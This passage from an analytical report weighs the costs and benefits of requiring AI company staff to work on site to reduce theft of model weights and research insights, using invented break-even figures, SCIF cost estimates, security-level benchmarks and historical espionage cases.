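| Change to the example | Net fall in the yearly chance of theft | Break-even loss |
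|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 points | $40 billion |
| p is 20 percent | 2.75 points | $7.3 billion |
| f is 40 percent | 1.25 points | $16 billion |
| f is 5 percent | Theft becomes more likely | None |
| e is 50 percent | 0.25 points | $80 billion |
| g is zero | 0.75 points | $27 billion |
| g is 0.5 percent | 0.25 points | $80 billion |
| C is $20 million | 0.5 points | $4 billion |

Nobody has good figures for these quantities. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, lists the likelihood of weight theft as an open question. For f and e, the public evidence does not show whether remote and on-site staff with the same access steal at different rates. The nearest substitute is the old collection of 50 insider thefts, in which blocking remote connections would have interrupted at most 14 to 46 percent of cases. Using 14 and 46 percent for f × e gives break-even losses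 of about $44 billion and $10 billion, respectively. Those percentages cover only insiders, at a time when few people worked from home.

The value of e also depends on who is attacking, because a thief who loses one route may take another. An amateur probably won't, but managed laptops and hardware keys already stop most amateurs. An intelligence service with 1,000 people and $1 billion will move on to a supplier or a planted employee, so against that attacker the attendance rule might stop almost nothing on its own. The rule becomes more valuable once the company has closed the other routes, so a company that starts with it is adopting the measures in the wrong order. This helps explain why the benchmarks ban remote work outright only at the top level, alongside isolated networks and vetted suppliers.

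### How large the loss might be

Replacing a stolen model would cost far less than $40 billion. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. The company would also still have its own copy. The loss therefore has to come from what the thief does with the model.

Commercially, that is the developer's lead over its rivals. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that thieves could erase "potentially years of technological advantage". The leading companies' market values give some idea of what such a lead is worth. TechRadar's *Anthropic staff told to work from home* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic was seeking a valuation of around $2 trillion, and $40 billion is 2 percent of that. A theft that gave a strong competitor the company's best model and the methods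 behind it could plausibly do $40 billion of damage, but the theft of a model due for replacement in three months probably would not. Court awards are no guide to such losses; Ding's restitution for the Google files, for example, was about $189,000.

The other part of the loss falls on people outside the company. A thief would have, in RAND's words, a "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse" the model, and could pass on copies. If criminals used a copy to attack hospitals, the developer would not bear most of the cost. A company that counts only its own losses may therefore reject a rule that would be worthwhile for the public. A government that wants the rule for that reason could reasonably pay for some of it.

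### What the rule costs

The least certain numbers in the example are g and the assumed loss of a tenth of output. That loss has three parts, which behave differently: some people never join, some leave, and those who stay work more slowly.

Companies care about the first two. According to the Reuters report, OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to keep a fairly open research culture partly because it attracts employees. Working from home is a different benefit, but it appeals to people who can choose among the same employers. If the rule made 100 of the 2,000 staff resign and each post stayed empty for six months, the lost work would be worth $50 million, a quarter of the assumed C. That would be a one-off cost, but if the company also found it harder to recruit, vacancies would last longer every year afterwards.

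How many people resign depends on how often staff already come in. A company whose staff come in three days a week would ask for two more. The change would be much larger at Anthropic, which expects staff on site about one day in four, and more of them presumably chose the job with that flexibility in mind.

How much work slows down depends mainly on the kind of room. In an ordinary office, people use the same tools as at home, and some may get more done beside their colleagues, so productivity might fall by a few percent or not at all. If C is 1 percent of output, the break-even loss falls to $4 billion.

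Isolated rooms are far more expensive and disruptive. Precision Federal, a contractor that describes AI work on classified networks, points out that engineers in a SCIF cannot review code remotely, debug from home late at night or pair up over a video call. The computing power must also be inside the SCIF or on an approved classified network. The company estimates that a room with two or three workstations and a conference room costs $250,000 to $750,000 to build and $50,000 to $150,000 a year to run. At three people to a room, seating 2,000 people would cost $167 million to $500 million to build, plus $33 million to $100 million a year to run. Larger rooms should be much cheaper per person, so these totals are closer to an upper limit. The per-room figures are one contractor's estimates for government work.

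Rules about data and tools slow the work further. At ISL4, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues bar staff who handle sensitive insights from using AI coding assistants that run on another company's servers. An AI developer could supply its own, but would have to run them inside the closed network. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues requires the company to hold all outside data in a separate area until software and then a person have checked it for hidden attacks, so a researcher who wants a newly published dataset would have to wait. Thiergart and colleagues admit that the best available checks are insufficient against sophisticated attackers, so the company would accept the delay without getting full protection. At ISL5, the constraints allow no exceptions even when systems are down.

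An essay on the LessWrong forum, *Take SCIFs, it's dangerous to go alone*, is more optimistic and says secure rooms provide a lot of security for a little investment. It names the same two drawbacks, upkeep and inconvenience, and leaves a concrete analysis for later. But it is about outside auditors who need to examine a model. An auditor may spend a few weeks a year in the room, while a researcher works there all year, so a delay that an auditor would barely notice could take up much of a researcher's week.

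Even a rule that passes the test may not be the best use of the money. OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August 2026, according to Reuters. The invented C of $200 million would pay for 200 engineers at the assumed $1 million each. They could protect against attacks from any location by separating code repositories, reviewing internal tools and looking for stray copies of weights. If that reduced the chance of theft by more than 0.5 points, the company should do it before changing where anyone works.

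### Risks the rule adds

Some of the risk comes from staff who get round the rule. Nghia Pho took NSA files home because he wanted to work in the evenings, and the files ended up on a computer his employer could not inspect. If one in 100 of the 2,000 staff did the same, there would be 20 unprotected collections of files. If each had a one in 8,000 chance per year of being the source of a theft, the total would reach the assumed g of 0.25 percent. The chance is probably higher for a home computer that runs games and unlicensed software. The company here already blocks copying on managed laptops, which removes most of this risk, but staff could still take home paper or photographs.

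Some resentful employees stay, and a few of them may become willing to steal. Others leave and take what they know with them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues added former employees to RAND's list of attack methods, and note that some may not realise that what they remember is secret. A 5 percent yearly chance of theft, spread evenly over 2,000 staff, is about one in 40,000 each. If the 100 people who resigned were each still as likely to be the source of a leak as before, they would add 0.25 percentage points, which equals g. This applies only to insights, because people who leave lose their access to weights, and the risk fades as the ideas they remember go out of date.

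A site also depends on its guards. In 2026 Anthropic told its San Francisco staff to work from home for two days because it feared a strike by guards from its contractor, Allied Universal. TechRadar reports that the union had not called a strike vote and denied threatening a strike on those days. Anthropic could send people home because they were already equipped to work remotely. Under an on-site-only rule, it would have had to choose between leaving the building unguarded and stopping work. With the invented figures and 250 working days a year, two lost days would cost $16 million, and a labour dispute could last for weeks. A company could prepare for this by hiring a second contractor or employing its own guards.

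Bringing staff together gives spies a single place to target. In 1945 the Soviet Union gave the US embassy in Moscow a carved wooden seal with a listening device inside, and US intelligence did not discover it until 1952. In 2004 Australian agents posing as aid workers bugged the cabinet room in East Timor while renovating government offices. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite both cases, along with a directional microphone that can pick up speech from 150 metres. Spies can also use equipment that the company itself installs. Researchers found in 2018 that attackers could turn a common brand of meeting-room touch panel into a spying device, and in 2021 intruders gained access to video from customers of Verkada, a security camera company.

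A spy would get less from bugging any one researcher's home than from bugging the office. But a company can search one building for bugs every week and cannot search 2,000 homes, so whether on-site work raises or lowers the risk from bugs depends on whether the company does the searches. OpenAI found a recorder in its conference room about two days after someone apparently planted it, which was quick, but its staff may have found it by luck.

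### A rule for weight custodians alone

Most of the cost comes from applying the rule to everyone. RAND's SL3 benchmark allows at most 70 people to copy the weights or work on them directly. If the rule reduced their output by the same tenth, applying it only to them would cost $7 million a year. If the added risk shrinks in proportion to headcount, g falls to about 0.009 percent.

Suppose half of the thefts that the wider rule would stop go through these custodians. The narrow rule then lowers the yearly chance of theft by about 0.37 percentage points, and the break-even loss is $1.9 billion instead of $40 billion. Adding ten people at $1 million each to cover nights, since nobody may connect from home, raises the break-even loss to about $4.6 billion.

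Extending the rule to the other 1,930 staff would cost another $193 million and lower the chance of theft by a further 0.13 percentage points. The extension would break even only if a theft caused a loss of about $144 billion. A company that compared only the full rule with no rule would miss this, because the comparison combines the extension with the cheaper, more effective part of the rule.

The figure of one half is invented, but the result does not depend much on it. At a loss of $40 billion, the narrow rule is worthwhile if custodians account for more than 3.5 percent of the preventable thefts. Custodians also make up 3.5 percent of the staff, so the rule only requires that a preventable theft be more likely to happen through a custodian than through the average employee, which is almost certainly true for thefts of weights.

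It is harder to find out who the custodians are. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) explains that many people end up with access to the weights because collecting data and training a model takes many teams. With 500 custodians instead of 70, the break-even loss rises to $16 billion under the same assumptions. The paper describes a dedicated team that monitors how each person uses their access and looks for chances to reduce it. That work should come first, since each person removed from the list lowers the cost of the rule. It also has to cover copies on researchers' own machines, which Thiergart said still existed in 2025.

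The SL5 draft sorts staff into five tiers, which offer a way to apply the on-site rule to only a few people. The tiers differ in how thoroughly the company vets staff, how closely it monitors them and what they agree to. Staff in the lowest tier pass basic checks and sign an ordinary confidentiality agreement. Those in the top tiers go through interviews with them and their referees, and accept restrictions that continue after they leave. On-site work could be another condition of the top tiers, with higher pay to compensate.

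The narrow rule does almost nothing to protect insights, because most of the people who know them are not custodians. The best candidates for a second group are the few teams whose ideas are valuable and can be stated briefly. These teams could work in a small approved office with a phone ban.

### What the experts disagree about

The experts Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted disagreed about advanced physical security. Most of those from intelligence called it essential for defending against states, while some from traditional cybersecurity doubted its value. They were arguing about how to secure buildings, and someone on either side could still allow remote work at lower security levels.

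Each side can point to real events. Intelligence agencies have bugged embassies and cabinet rooms, and because they keep quiet about their successes, people who have worked for them may know of many more cases than the public does. Those people may also expect physical spying where an attacker could use easier methods. The publicly known intrusions at AI companies have mostly come through accounts and software, which fits the cybersecurity view. But a company usually learns of those intrusions from its logs or from the intruder, and neither would reveal a bug that works well. Both sides could be right about different attackers. Shielding a room makes little sense while an outsider can reach the company's code through a chatbot account, but it makes much more sense once the company has closed that route.

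The experts also disagreed about whether strong security was worth the lost productivity for a particular organisation. Those who stressed the need for strong security mostly accepted that it would greatly reduce productivity, and those who stressed the lost productivity mostly accepted the need for strong security. In the terms of the test, they roughly agreed that C is large but disagreed about L and p, and more research on security controls won't settle that disagreement.

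The panel was better placed to judge the security benefits than the lost productivity. Of the 20 participants, four were security engineers, four were security leaders, three specialised in human intelligence, three specialised in hardware, and one listed AI research as their expertise. In sorting the panel's comments, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues gave eliminating remote work and building SCIFs as examples of measures that take high effort or cost. The panel was not required to estimate how much research would be lost.

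### Speed now and rooms later

Will DePue, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, wrote on X that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" while competition is so tense, according to Reuters. Five people familiar with OpenAI told Reuters that staff had raised security concerns for years, and some came to believe that managers cared more about keeping pace with rivals than about security. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states.

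This reluctance is easier to defend than it sounds when the effects are measured in lead time. A company that works 10 percent more slowly for a year falls about 36 days behind. If a theft would wipe out a two-year lead, lowering its yearly chance by 0.5 percentage points saves less than four days on average. With these invented figures, the company loses ten times as much lead as the rule protects, and the rule would break even only if it slowed research by 1 percent.

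That calculation leaves out the harm stolen models could do to others, and it assumes that rivals don't slow down too. If a law or an agreement put every leading developer under the same rule, none would lose ground to the others, although developers in countries outside the agreement would gain. The rule may therefore make sense for the leading developers as a group even if it looks irrational for one company. DePue's claim is about what leaders will do under competition, and it could be accurate even if the rule's benefits to the public outweighed its harms.

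Thiergart and colleagues answer the objection about speed by proposing that companies start now on secure facilities, which take years to complete, and decide later whether to use them. Researchers would keep their present arrangements, and the company would bear the productivity loss C only after it decided to switch. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes the goal as reaching SL5 while maintaining productivity and national competitiveness.

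An example shows when it is worth building the rooms early. Suppose the loss from a theft might rise to $200 billion within a few years. The full rule would then save an average of $1 billion a year and cost $200 million a year, a net gain of $800 million a year. A company that already has the rooms can switch in six months, while one that has to build them needs two years. Switching 18 months sooner is worth $1.2 billion, so spending $120 million on early construction makes sense if the chance of needing the rooms is above one in ten.

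The rule may also reduce productivity less over the same period. Thiergart and colleagues note that OpenAI expects automated researchers by 2028. If AI systems did most of the research, the location of human staff would affect output less, while the models would be worth more to a thief. An on-site-only rule that doesn't add enough security to justify the lost productivity in 2026 could easily do so a few years later at the same company.

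The main risk of building early is building the wrong thing. The SL5 standard is still a first draft, and a hardened office in San Francisco would be of little use for the most sensitive work if its encrypted link to the data centre could not withstand attacks by the strongest states. It would be safer to begin with commitments that make sense under any version of the standard, such as leasing an office in a building that the company can later seal, or agreeing early with chip suppliers on security features. Thiergart and colleagues say such features take years to develop and that customers cannot influence them after the design stage.
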